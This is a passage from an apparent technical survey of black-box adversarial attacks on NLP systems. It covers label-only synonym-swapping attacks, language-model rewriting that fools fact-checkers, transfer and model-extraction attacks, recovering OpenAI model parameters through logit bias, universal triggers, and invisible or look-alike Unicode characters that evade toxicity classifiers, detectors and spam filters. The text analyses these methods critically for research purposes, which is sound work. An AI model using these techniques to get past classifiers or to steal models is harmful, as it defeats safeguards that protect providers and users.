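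One random move gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. According to *HQA-Attack* (2024), LeapAttack uses the Monte Carlo method, which makes the estimate from random samples. Guo, Zhong and colleagues add that LeapAttack switches between words and vectors, which makes the gradient more useful for discrete text. HQA-Attack restores as many original words as it can, then chooses an order in which to improve the remaining positions. At each position, it uses one intermediate synonym to predict a good direction, so it doesn't have to query every synonym. If three attempts to improve a text fail, it returns to an earlier text.

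Other attacks try to recover the word ranking that confidence scores would have provided. *LimeAttack* (2023) uses LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's decision on a single text. LIME removes words at random, records the predicted label for each version, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If the label stays positive in 18 of 20 versions that keep "superb" but in only 6 of 20 that lack it, "superb" gets a large weight, even though the classifier returned only labels. LimeAttack then changes the highest-ranked words in the original text, so it doesn't have to repair a heavily altered version. *TextHacker* (2022) starts from an altered text but also learns which words matter, by updating a table whenever an edit changes the label.

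### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold the label in place

LimeAttack scores words one at a time, so it can miss words that matter together. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the original text, but it looks for a set of words sufficient to keep the label unchanged. The retention precision p_S of a set S is the probability that the label stays the same when the attack keeps every word in S and randomly replaces others with an "unknown word" marker. S is a pivot set if p_S is probably at least 0.85, and the attack prefers the smallest such set.

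For the sentence "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more reliably than keeping any other single word, but still fell short of the threshold. Keeping both "great" and "character" passed it. In a review that began "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", neither of which is positive by itself, while LimeAttack chose "even" and "it".

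Measuring p_S exactly would take far too many queries, so Liang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here each candidate set is a machine, and a play is one query with a randomly masked text that keeps the set intact. The steps are as follows:

1. The attack makes a few queries for each candidate and calculates a range in which its true p_S probably lies.
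2. It makes further queries only where they help most. These go to the leading candidate with the lowest lower limit and to the trailing candidate with the highest upper limit, because this pair is the hardest to separate.
3. When the ranges are far enough apart, it keeps the best set. If that set falls short of 0.85, it tries adding each remaining word and repeats the process.
4. It replaces the pivot words with near neighbours in embedding space, choosing the adversarial version closest to the original text. If queries remain, it moves on to other words, in order of their estimated retention precision.

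Retention also helps where deletion fails. In "The acting is superb and the script is brilliant", keeping either adjective preserves the label, so both get high scores.

Liang and colleagues' settings make the bandit algorithm's formal guarantee very weak. They allow an error of 0.9 in p_S, which ranges from 0 to 1, and a failure probability of 0.85. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed only to choose a set within 0.9 of the best one at least 15% of the time, which almost any choice would satisfy. An experiment that replaced the pivot set with random words gives better evidence that searching for pivot words helps. Against a recurrent network with 100 queries per text, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp, so random words still achieved most of the same success.

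With the same limit of 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR sentences against BERT, compared with 41.3% for the best rival, HyGloadAttack. Both succeeded on 9.7% of the much longer Yelp reviews. Liang and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, which had to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics. PivotAttack succeeded on 93.5% of these questions when the model worked from instructions alone (zero-shot) and on 46.2% after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

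The 93.5% success rate is hard to interpret because zero-shot Qwen2.5 answered only 23.7% of the Yahoo questions correctly before any attack. Liang and colleagues define the success rate as the proportion of "successfully misclassified examples", which may or may not include texts that the model already got wrong. The results suggest that it does, because in all 40 combinations of a model and a classification dataset, every attack's success rate is higher than the model's original error rate. The last column of the table gives the success rates recalculated on that assumption.

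| Target and dataset | Original accuracy | Reported success rate | Share of correct answers flipped, if the reported rate includes earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 85.0% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| BERT, Yelp | 96.5% | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, Yahoo | 23.7% | 93.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yahoo | 64.0% | 46.2% | 15.9% |

On either reading, the zero-shot model's few correct answers were easy to overturn, and fine-tuning made the model more accurate and harder to attack.

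### LBA: sampling combinations of changes

LBA, by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, uses the standard approach of starting with an altered text. Unlike a greedy search, it can repeatedly revisit any of the positions changed at the start.

It borrows a rule from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a way to draw samples from a distribution too complicated to sample directly. Each step proposes a small random change. The rule always accepts a sufficiently good proposal and sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets the search leave a dead end.

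LBA's proposal x′ replaces the word at one randomly chosen position in the current text x with a random synonym. The attack scores each text by π = A × Q:

- **A** estimates how likely the change is to fool the model. LBA counts how often each position has appeared among the changes in the adversarial examples found so far, then turns the counts into weights with a softmax. A position with a count of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a count of 1.
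- **Q** measures quality. Half of it depends on how many words LBA has restored since the start and a quarter on similarity to the original. Grammar and fluency make up the rest.

The probability of accepting the proposal depends on

α = min(1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / [π(x) g(x′ | x)]),

where the two g terms are a correction based on how similar each text is to the original. Suppose that they cancel out, that the current text scores 0.4 and that the proposal scores 0.3. Then α is 0.75. LBA accepts the proposal if α exceeds a random number, which happens 75% of the time if the number is drawn from between 0 and 1.

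Calculating α requires no query, so LBA can reject any number of poor proposals and submit only those it accepts. It also chooses queries whose answers are hard to predict. In an experiment on MR, 28.8% of the texts it submitted fooled BERT, which corresponds to about 0.87 bits of information per query. When Guo, Zhong and colleagues removed A from the score, the share fell to 21.8%, and the final texts had more changed words.

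Metropolis-Hastings theory describes behavior after many steps. Because LBA's smallest query limit is 50 and its scores change as the counts build up, its results are better evidence for LBA than the theory is.

The table gives the average share of words changed in successful attacks on BERT using MR sentences. The "genetic" attack comes from Maheshwary and colleagues.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
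|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 30.95% | 27.17% | 24.14% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.56% | 16.91% | 15.76% |
| LeapAttack | 23.63% | 16.96% | 14.66% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.15% | 16.23% | 14.42% |
| LBA | 14.03% | 12.41% | 12.05% |
| *Success rate of all five* | *90.66%* | *93.57%* | *94.61%* |

All five attacks have the same success rate because Guo, Zhong and colleagues gave them the same random starting method. An attack succeeds once it finds a text that fools the model, and the remaining queries only improve that text. The 90.66% success rate therefore reflects the random start, and LBA's contribution is that it changes fewer words. Its lead is largest with few queries and shrinks as the number of queries grows, but it remains large on long texts. On IMDB with 400 queries, LBA changed 4.21% of the words, compared with 14.14% for TextHoaxer, the next best.

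Larger models were vulnerable too. With 50 queries per text on MR, the random start succeeded on 89.6% of texts against Llama 2 and 71.7% against a small version of GPT-4o. LBA changed 14.9% of the words against Llama 2 and 19.8% against the GPT-4o model, while competing attacks changed between 21% and 33%.

### Why the success rates don't compare

Three older attacks got very different results in the LBA and PivotAttack experiments, even though both used the same limit of 100 queries, the same dataset and the same type of model. Those differences are as large as the gap between LBA's 90.66% at 50 queries and PivotAttack's 47.5% at 100, so the gap is not good evidence that LBA is far stronger.

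| Attack on BERT, MR, 100 queries | Success rate in PivotAttack's tests | Words changed | Success rate in LBA's tests | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 36.6% | 5.3% | 93.57% | 27.17% |
| TextHoaxer | 37.0% | 4.9% | 93.57% | 16.91% |
| LeapAttack | 37.6% | 5.0% | 93.57% | 16.96% |

The most likely cause is the limit on changed words. PivotAttack's limit starts at 10%, which allows two changes in a 20-word sentence. LBA's tests apparently had no such limit, since the genetic attack changed an average of 39.3% of the words in AG News stories at the lowest query limit. The film review, for example, needs two changes in ten words, so an attack on it fails with a 10% limit but succeeds with a 20% limit.

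A strict limit also lowers the reported average share of changed words, because the average covers only successful attacks and the limit excludes texts that need many changes. PivotAttack's low 5.9% on MR therefore doesn't show that it changes a smaller share of words than LBA would on the same texts.

PivotAttack's own limit isn't fixed, either. It is

h = min(h_max, 0.1 + remaining queries / number of words),

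where h_max is a separate maximum. With nine queries left on an 18-word sentence, the second expression gives 60%, so the limit can be well above 10% until the queries run out. Liang and colleagues tested a fixed limit of 10% against the recurrent network. The success rate fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. The best rivals had scored 48.3% and 14.5%, so PivotAttack's lead on these two datasets depended on its looser limit.

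Different rules can also make label-only attacks appear to beat score-based ones, as in the random start's large lead over TextFooler on MR with 50 queries. TextFooler uses about 20 of the 50 queries to rank words, and it rejects substitutes that fall below its similarity thresholds. The random start uses every query to test an altered text and accepts any synonym on its list that is the same part of speech. With more queries, the gap can almost close. Against a recurrent network on MR, TextFooler's success rate rose from 27.0% with 50 queries to 95.6% with 150, while the label-only attacks' rate rose from 94.4% to 97.4%.

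Maheshwary and colleagues also reported better results than TextFooler's, but without a tight query limit. Their attack reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 7.4%, compared with 11.5% under TextFooler, and changed 10.7% of the words instead of 16.7%. TextFooler stops at its first success and never restores a word, whereas their attack continues to improve the text. Their attack also doesn't require a minimum similarity to the original text, although they discarded examples with more than 25% of the words changed.

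An attacker who has confidence scores can always ignore them, so these results don't show that the scores are useless. A fair test of how much the scores help would compare two attacks with the same starting texts, constraints and query limit, where only one has access to the scores.

Ye and colleagues adapted TextFooler and three other score-based attacks to use only labels, and started every attack in their comparison from an adversarial example. BERT's accuracy on MR was 1.0% under all four, and also under the genetic attack and TextHoaxer. The share of words changed ranged from 11.9% for TextHoaxer to 16.3% for TextFooler. Every attack had the same feedback, so the experiment compares methods of repairing a text and doesn't measure the value of better feedback.

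### Running several attacks in turn

Attacks that search in different ways fail on different texts. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) therefore runs three label-only attacks in a fixed order, with a shared limit of 1,000 queries. Each attack starts from the original text and uses whatever queries remain. The sequence stops when an attack produces a wrong label with at most 10% of the words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9.

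Chen and colleagues used 100 MR sentences and BERT to find a chain of attacks that combined a high success rate with few changed words, then kept the same order for all other datasets and models. The best chain ran HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard trains its own model to spot important words without querying the target. They searched with a genetic algorithm because they considered it impractical to test every chain, but seven attacks give only 210 ordered chains of three, and ten generations of 30 chains could involve about as much testing.

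Against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the chain succeeded on 42.0% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 37.5% for HQA-Attack alone. The gain on Yahoo was smaller, from 55.8% to 56.5%. A chain of the three attacks that did best individually on the MR sentences reached 40.1% on SST-2 and 49.5% on Yahoo. Chen and colleagues explain that strong attacks tend to succeed on the same texts, so a weaker attack that works differently can add more than another strong one.

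That explanation is plausible, but it can't account for the 49.5%. The chain of strongest attacks also begins with HQA-Attack, which gets the full 1,000 queries before the others start. The chain should therefore do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone, apart from random variation, but it scored 6.3 points lower. The standalone and combined tests may have used different rules.

The OASIS results also conflict with those for PivotAttack, although Liang and Xiao worked on both. TextHacker succeeded against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on 93.1% of the Yahoo questions in the PivotAttack tests but on 14.2% in the OASIS tests, which allowed ten times as many queries. The OASIS rate covers only texts that the model answered correctly before the attack. If the PivotAttack rate also includes texts that the model had already got wrong, the comparable figure is about 71%, still five times as high. The similarity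 requirement might explain the remaining gap, but a 10% limit on changed words probably doesn't, because TextHacker changed an average of only 4.0% of the words in the PivotAttack tests.

### Rewriting whole sentences

The attacks described so far swap individual words. A language model can instead reword the whole text, which gives the attacker far more ways to express the same meaning. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to automated fact-checkers, which retrieve evidence about a claim and judge whether it is true. An attack can succeed by disrupting either the retrieval or the judgment, but the attacker sees only the final answer.

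One language model rewrites a claim to fool a fact-checker, and another revises the rewriting strategy after each failure. Automatic checks reject rewrites that are incoherent or differ too much in meaning from the original. The attack can query the fact-checker up to ten times per claim and gets a yes-or-no answer each time. Ten such answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so the attack depends heavily on what the language models learned in training about rewording text.

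Bethany and colleagues tested it on 500 political claims. The word-swapping and character-swapping attacks in the comparison were CLARE, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler.

| Fact-checking system | Rewriting with feedback | Rewriting without feedback | Best of the four older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.34% | 35.92% | 2.18% |
| ICL | 30.35% | 20.11% | 3.90% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 14.55% | 1.16% |
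| ClaimBuster, an older system | 97.02% | 95.02% | 26.56% |

ClaimBuster finds evidence by matching words, so it often found no match for a reworded claim. Bethany and colleagues counted its "not enough information" responses as wrong, which helps explain the 97%.

Bethany and colleagues call the comparison with the older attacks "structurally asymmetric". The rewriting attack queried the fact-checkers directly. The older attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so the researchers ran them on a substitute model and then tested the resulting texts on the fact-checkers.

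Bethany and colleagues argue, based on the version without feedback, that rewriting itself accounts for most of the difference. That version never revised its strategy, but it could still try up to ten rewrites on the real system and keep any that worked. It therefore measures only what feedback added to the strategy, not the advantage of direct access. Their comparison doesn't include a label-only word-swapping attack on the same fact-checkers with the same limit of ten queries, which would separate the effect of rewriting from that of direct access.

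The success rates also depend on the automatic checks, because nobody reviewed the successful rewrites by hand. Many of them added words such as "might" and "reportedly", which can weaken a claim enough to change whether it is true. The results come from a single run, although the language models' output varies between runs.

The successful rewrites were also longer and harder to read than the originals. When Bethany and colleagues used a language model to simplify the text before fact-checking, the attack's success rates against the three modern systems fell to between 10.43% and 20.77%. They did not report results for an attacker who knows about the simplifier and adapts the attack to it.

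## Attacks prepared on a substitute model, or on none

An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for. The older attacks that Bethany and colleagues tested on fact-checkers relied on transfer, and they succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the three modern systems. Transfer rates vary widely, however, and an attacker can raise them by choosing or training a substitute that resembles the target.

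An attack prepared on a substitute model has to fool both the substitute and the target. If it finds adversarial examples on the substitute for 80% of texts, and 25% of those also fool the target, it succeeds against the target on only 20% of texts. Papers usually report the transfer rate, which is 25% in this example.

### Transfer between text classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers on AG News stories and MR film-review sentences. They attacked each model on 1,000 texts, with PWWS and with the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. They then tested 500 of the successful examples on every other model. The table gives average transfer rates for PWWS on AG News. The BERT family consists of BERT and two later variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

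| Examples made on | Sent to recurrent networks | Sent to convolutional networks | Sent to the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial examples made on BERT-family models fooled recurrent networks almost twice as often as examples made on recurrent networks fooled BERT-family models. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT models rely on more of the words in a text than recurrent networks do, so changing a few words has less effect.

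To find out which design choices affect transfer most, the researchers first measured transfer between two models that differed only in their random starting values, then changed one part of the design at a time. With PWWS on AG News, a different way of splitting text into tokens lowered the transfer rate by 28.6 percentage points, a different architecture by 19.7, different word embeddings by 8.5 and a different number of layers by 6.6. The genetic attack gave the same ranking, but the reductions were only 1.3 to 3.0 points, so the effect of a mismatch depends heavily on the attack.

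One of their examples suggests why tokens matter so much. When they replaced "Storage" in a news story with "entrepot" or "storehouse", many word-based models reacted identically to both. These models probably had neither word in their vocabulary and so gave both the same embedding, whereas a character-based model can tell them apart.

An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can attack several substitutes at once by averaging their outputs. Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose which models to combine. Examples made on these ensembles transferred better than those made on a single model, and in some cases better than those made on a model with the target's own design. Using more than six models brought little further gain.

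### Why the same text fools different models

Attacks may transfer between models because the models learned from similar data. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained two translation models on separate halves of a dataset. Of the attacks that worked on one, 11.5% also worked on the other. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), phrases chosen to fool a recurrent network trained on short film-review sentences lowered the accuracy of another trained on IMDB reviews by 18% to 34%. Similar data therefore seems to be enough for attacks to transfer, although the models in each pair also had the same architecture.

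Models may also inherit the same weaknesses from shared pretrained weights. The best evidence in Yuan and colleagues' results comes from classifiers built on ELMo, a pretrained network that computes word embeddings from context. Examples made on one ELMo classifier fooled another 67.9% of the time, the highest rate for any group. Examples from other kinds of model fooled ELMo classifiers only 30% to 41% of the time, so ELMo classifiers weren't simply easy to fool. But they also process text in the same way, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that similarity from the effect of the shared weights.

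The third explanation is that models trained on the same dataset all learn the same superficial cues. In the MR training data, "flaws" is associated with positive reviews and "flaw" with negative ones. A classifier that has learned this chance association will react when one word replaces the other, although the change means almost nothing to a reader.

Yuan and colleagues tested this idea by turning such cues into replacement rules. They measured how far each permitted substitution in the training texts moved an ensemble of six models away from the correct label, then averaged the results for each pair of words. To attack a new text, they applied the strongest rules, changing up to 30% of the words. They built a second set of rules without a model, using only counts of how often each word appeared with each label. The table gives success rates.

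| Attack | Queries per text | AG News, all 63 models | AG News, BERT | MR, all 63 models | MR, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| Rules from the ensemble | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| PWWS | 98 to 178 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Genetic | 131 to 498 | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

The word-count rules succeeded more than half as often as PWWS in every column, which is strong evidence that dataset cues account for much of the transfer. The ensemble's rules nearly matched PWWS on AG News without any queries. They also worked on natural language inference, where they fooled three models that were not used to make them on 68% to 74% of texts, about as often as TextFooler did. However, some of the rules change more than the wording. One turned "Nortel Networks" into "Nortel Web", which a reader would notice even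 though the story's correct topic stays the same.

### Copying the target

An attacker who can query the target can send it many texts, record its outputs, and train a substitute on the resulting pairs, rather than rely on a ready-made substitute that may not resemble the target. This is called model extraction, or model stealing. The attacker then has all the parameters of the copy and can run any gradient-based attack on it.

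Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied four BERT-based systems without the original training data. They used two sets of queries, one taken from Wikipedia and one made of random words. For tasks with two inputs, they added simple rules. For inference, for example, they made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. The attacker's model started from the public version of BERT, which was already trained on general English text, so it needed to learn only the task. The table gives accuracy, except for SQuAD, the question-answering dataset that Jia and Liang attacked, where it gives F1. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

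| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy, Wikipedia text | Copy, Wikipedia text, labels only | Copy, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| MNLI, inference | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| SQuAD, questions | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | – | 79.1 |
| BoolQ, yes or no | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 66.0 | – |

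The BoolQ copy's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, its accuracy rose to 72.7%. A copy with high accuracy can still behave differently from the original. On questions about Wikipedia passages of the kind used for the queries, the SQuAD copy's answers had an F1 of only 59.2 against the original's. An attacker needs the two models to make the same mistakes on altered texts, which accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't measure.

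In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured whether attacks prepared on a copy of a model also work on the original. They copied BERT classifiers using news articles or product reviews from other sources, put typing errors in the words with the largest gradients in the copy, and sent the altered texts to the original model. The costs are based on Google's prices at the time.

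| Dataset | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, sentiment | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% |
| Yelp, sentiment | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% |
| AG News, topic | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Blog posts, topic | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% |

With five times as many queries, the transfer rate rose to 76.5% for blog posts and 53.6% for AG News, but didn't rise for Trustpilot. He and colleagues define the transfer rate as the original model's error rate on the altered texts, so it may count texts the model would have got wrong anyway. That matters most for Trustpilot, where the model misclassified 14.5% of unaltered reviews.

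Attacks transferred more often when the copy was the same size as the original. On AG News, the transfer rate was 59.3% when both were the large version of BERT and 47.5% when both were the smaller version, but 37.2% and 42.7% when the sizes differed. This fits the explanation based on shared pretrained weights, since the two versions of BERT have different pretrained weights.

He and colleagues also argue that copying itself makes attacks transfer better, because their method outperformed DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler. But they ran all four attacks on the copy, so the comparison shows only that their gradient-guided typing errors transferred better than the other edits. To show that copying helps, an experiment has to compare the copy with a substitute that was not trained on the target's answers.

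### Imitating commercial translators

Wallace, Stern and Song made that comparison with commercial translation systems, which return a translation but no probabilities. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a model on each system's German output. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Google's system, for example, scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5.

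The attack on the copies used HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist 50 replacement tokens at each position, then tested them. In "targeted flips", the goal was to turn a chosen word of the translation into its opposite. This method produced the earlier example, in which changing 100F to 102F made the German translation give the temperature as 22C. The last column multiplies the success rate on the copy by the transfer rate.

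| System | Success on the copy | Transfer to the real system | Success on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

A second attack produced gibberish that the systems translated as threats or insults, and 11.0% to 17.5% of these inputs transferred. As a control, Wallace and colleagues attacked a translation model trained on public data instead of Google's translations. Only 8.8% of those attacks transferred to Google, about half the rate for attacks developed on the copy. Most attacks that fooled the copy still failed on the real system. The researchers chose their example sentences by hand, so the examples don't indicate how often such errors occur.

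### Recovering actual parameters

A copy imitates the target's behaviour but has different parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered actual parameters from OpenAI models through the company's public interface.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. Every list of four scores is then a combination of the same two columns of W, so any list is a combination of two others that are not multiples of each other. An attacker can learn h by collecting lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. From the same lists, the attacker can recover W, up to an unknown transformation of the internal numbers.

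The interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but users could add a bias to the score of any token. The attack added a large bias to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five. It then compared them with the token that was originally most likely and subtracted the bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave a complete list of scores.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada model for about $4 and of babbage for about $12. They also found the hidden dimension h of two versions of GPT-3.5, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. They had OpenAI's permission, and the company confirmed the sizes. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Banning queries that use both the bias and the log-probabilities, an option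 the paper discusses, would make the attack about ten times as expensive but wouldn't stop it.

These parameters aren't enough for a white-box attack on text, because calculating a gradient at the input requires every layer. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to get beyond the last one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) likewise reports that researchers have stolen only isolated components of large language models. For now, a trained copy is more useful for making adversarial examples.

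### Triggers that work on many texts

Most attacks search again for every text. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that an attacker finds once and then adds to any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger t that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong answer ỹ:

minimise over t the average of L(ỹ, f(t; x)) over texts x.

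Here (t; x) is the text with the trigger in front. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with a trigger such as "the the the" and adds it to a batch of texts.
2. It calculates the gradient at each trigger token and averages it over the batch.
3. It uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for each token, tests them on the batch, and keeps the best few triggers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

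Against a sentiment classifier, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though Wallace and colleagues had banned words that express sentiment.

On SNLI, an inference dataset, the attack added a single word to the start of the second sentence in pairs where that sentence follows from the first. Adding "nobody" lowered the accuracy of three models from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.50%, including one model that was not used in the search. "Nobody" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable. But "championship", which does not have that effect, also lowered all three models' accuracy to below 1%. On pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, the attack lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

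The trigger words closely match cues in the dataset. "Nobody" is the word in SNLI's second sentences most strongly associated with the label "contradiction". An attacker can find such words by counting how often each word appears with each label. When Wallace and colleagues chose "tv" this way, one model's accuracy on the first kind of pair fell to 1.45%.

The attack on question answering puts a trigger in front of SQuAD paragraphs and succeeds only if the model returns exactly the answer planted in the trigger. Like AddOneSent, it does not query the target model, but it uses the same words for every paragraph. The search for the trigger used only the basic version of BiDAF.

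| Question type | Planted answer | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | donald trump | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| when | january 2014 | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| where | new york | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| why | a violent phrase | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |

The "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo version than on the model it was made for. The trigger's success rate rose to 72.9% after Wallace and colleagues queried the ELMo version to choose which tokens to remove. Word associations explain only part of these results, because triggers built from the most strongly associated words did little better than the planted answer alone. The models also seem to select an answer that fits the question word. When the researchers cut each question down to "who?", "when?" or "where?", the triggers worked on BiDAF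 every time.

Triggers can transfer to stronger models and to commercial systems. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers* found that triggers made on a recurrent network lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. In the translation experiments, adding the German word "Siehe" seven times made Systran's output almost unrelated to its original translations. Another phrase, found on the copy of Bing, made Bing itself leave out the text after it in 76 of 100 tests.

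Most of these triggers are obvious gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can detect them and describes an attempt to generate triggers that read naturally.

### Characters that readers can't see

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbered characters, nearly always using the Unicode standard, and different sequences can look the same on a screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploit this difference in four ways:

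- **Invisible characters**, such as a space of zero width. One placed inside "superb" can make a model read two unfamiliar fragments.
- **Look-alike letters**, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a". The word may then be missing from the model's vocabulary.
- **Reordering**, which uses control characters that change the direction of the displayed text. A sentence that appears as "Send money to account 1234" can contain the digits 4321, and a translation system duly gave the account number as 4321.
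- **Deletion**, which adds a character followed by a backspace. The reader sees neither, but the model processes both.

Readers see the original text, so the correct answer stays the same, unlike in many synonym attacks. In one example, a toxicity classifier's score for an insulting comment fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

Boucher and colleagues used a population search that queried the target model to choose where to put the characters. They tested eight models, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft. A single change could significantly reduce performance, and three were enough to make most of the models useless.

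An attacker can also work without queries, a substitute model or any knowledge of the detector. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) describes an attack that needs only a table of similar letters. It replaced every "e" and "a" in machine-written texts with a Cyrillic look-alike, and a RoBERTa-based detector then recognised only 0.26% of the altered texts as machine-written.

Criminals have used this method too. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security team Avanan discovered in 2018 that attackers had put zero-width characters in malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters in Office 365. Boucher and colleagues found that Google Search returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" but none when the phrase contained 250 invisible characters. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used unusual encodings to manipulate results on Google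 and Bing. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode* names Bing's GPT-4 chatbot as another target.

A provider can remove many of these characters before the text reaches the model, but some languages need them. The provider can also turn the text into an image and read it back with software, so that the model receives what a person would see. *When Vision Fails* (2023) reports that attackers can defeat this too, by adding small accent marks that people barely notice but the image-reading software misreads.

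### What withholding access achieves

Keeping a model's parameters secret or withholding its confidence scores makes gradient-based attacks harder and less reliable, but doesn't rule them out. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, copies trained on labels alone were less accurate than those trained on full probabilities by under one point. Withholding scores had a larger effect on the attacks themselves in experiments by He and colleagues. When the target returned only labels, the transfer rate fell from 47.5% to 33.0% on AG News and from 64.9% to 51.4% on blog posts.

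A query limit would have to be strict to prevent copying. Krishna and colleagues used about 6,700 queries, a tenth of the number in the table, to make a copy that was 89.6% accurate on SST-2. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts.

Copying the target model makes more sense the more texts an attacker wants to get past it. He and colleagues used 112,000 queries to copy the AG News classifier. TextFooler needed an average of 357 queries per story in Jin and colleagues' tests, so 112,000 queries would be enough to attack about 314 stories directly. Someone with a single article to disguise would therefore need far fewer queries by attacking the target itself. A spammer with thousands of messages can use the copy to make more adversarial examples without querying the target again, although many will fail.

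This attacker benefits greatly from being able to check the results. If each targeted flip had an independent 22% chance of fooling Google, trying five versions would give the attacker a 71% chance of at least one success. The real gain is probably smaller, because examples made on one copy tend to share faults. The measured transfer rates come mostly from models released between 2018 and 2020, and they may not hold for current systems, given the weak transfer to fact-checkers in 2026.

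## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

Edits that change the correct answer inflate an attack's success rate, because a classifier that changes its output to match is counted as fooled even though it is right. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) raised this objection early, arguing that edits must leave the "should-be" output unchanged. It found that few of the attacks it reviewed took this into account.

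TextFooler seems to change the meaning of some texts, although Jin and colleagues presented it as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. Morris and colleagues reprint one of its successes against BERT, in which the original review praised three film-makers for a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the altered review negative.

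### How synonyms drift

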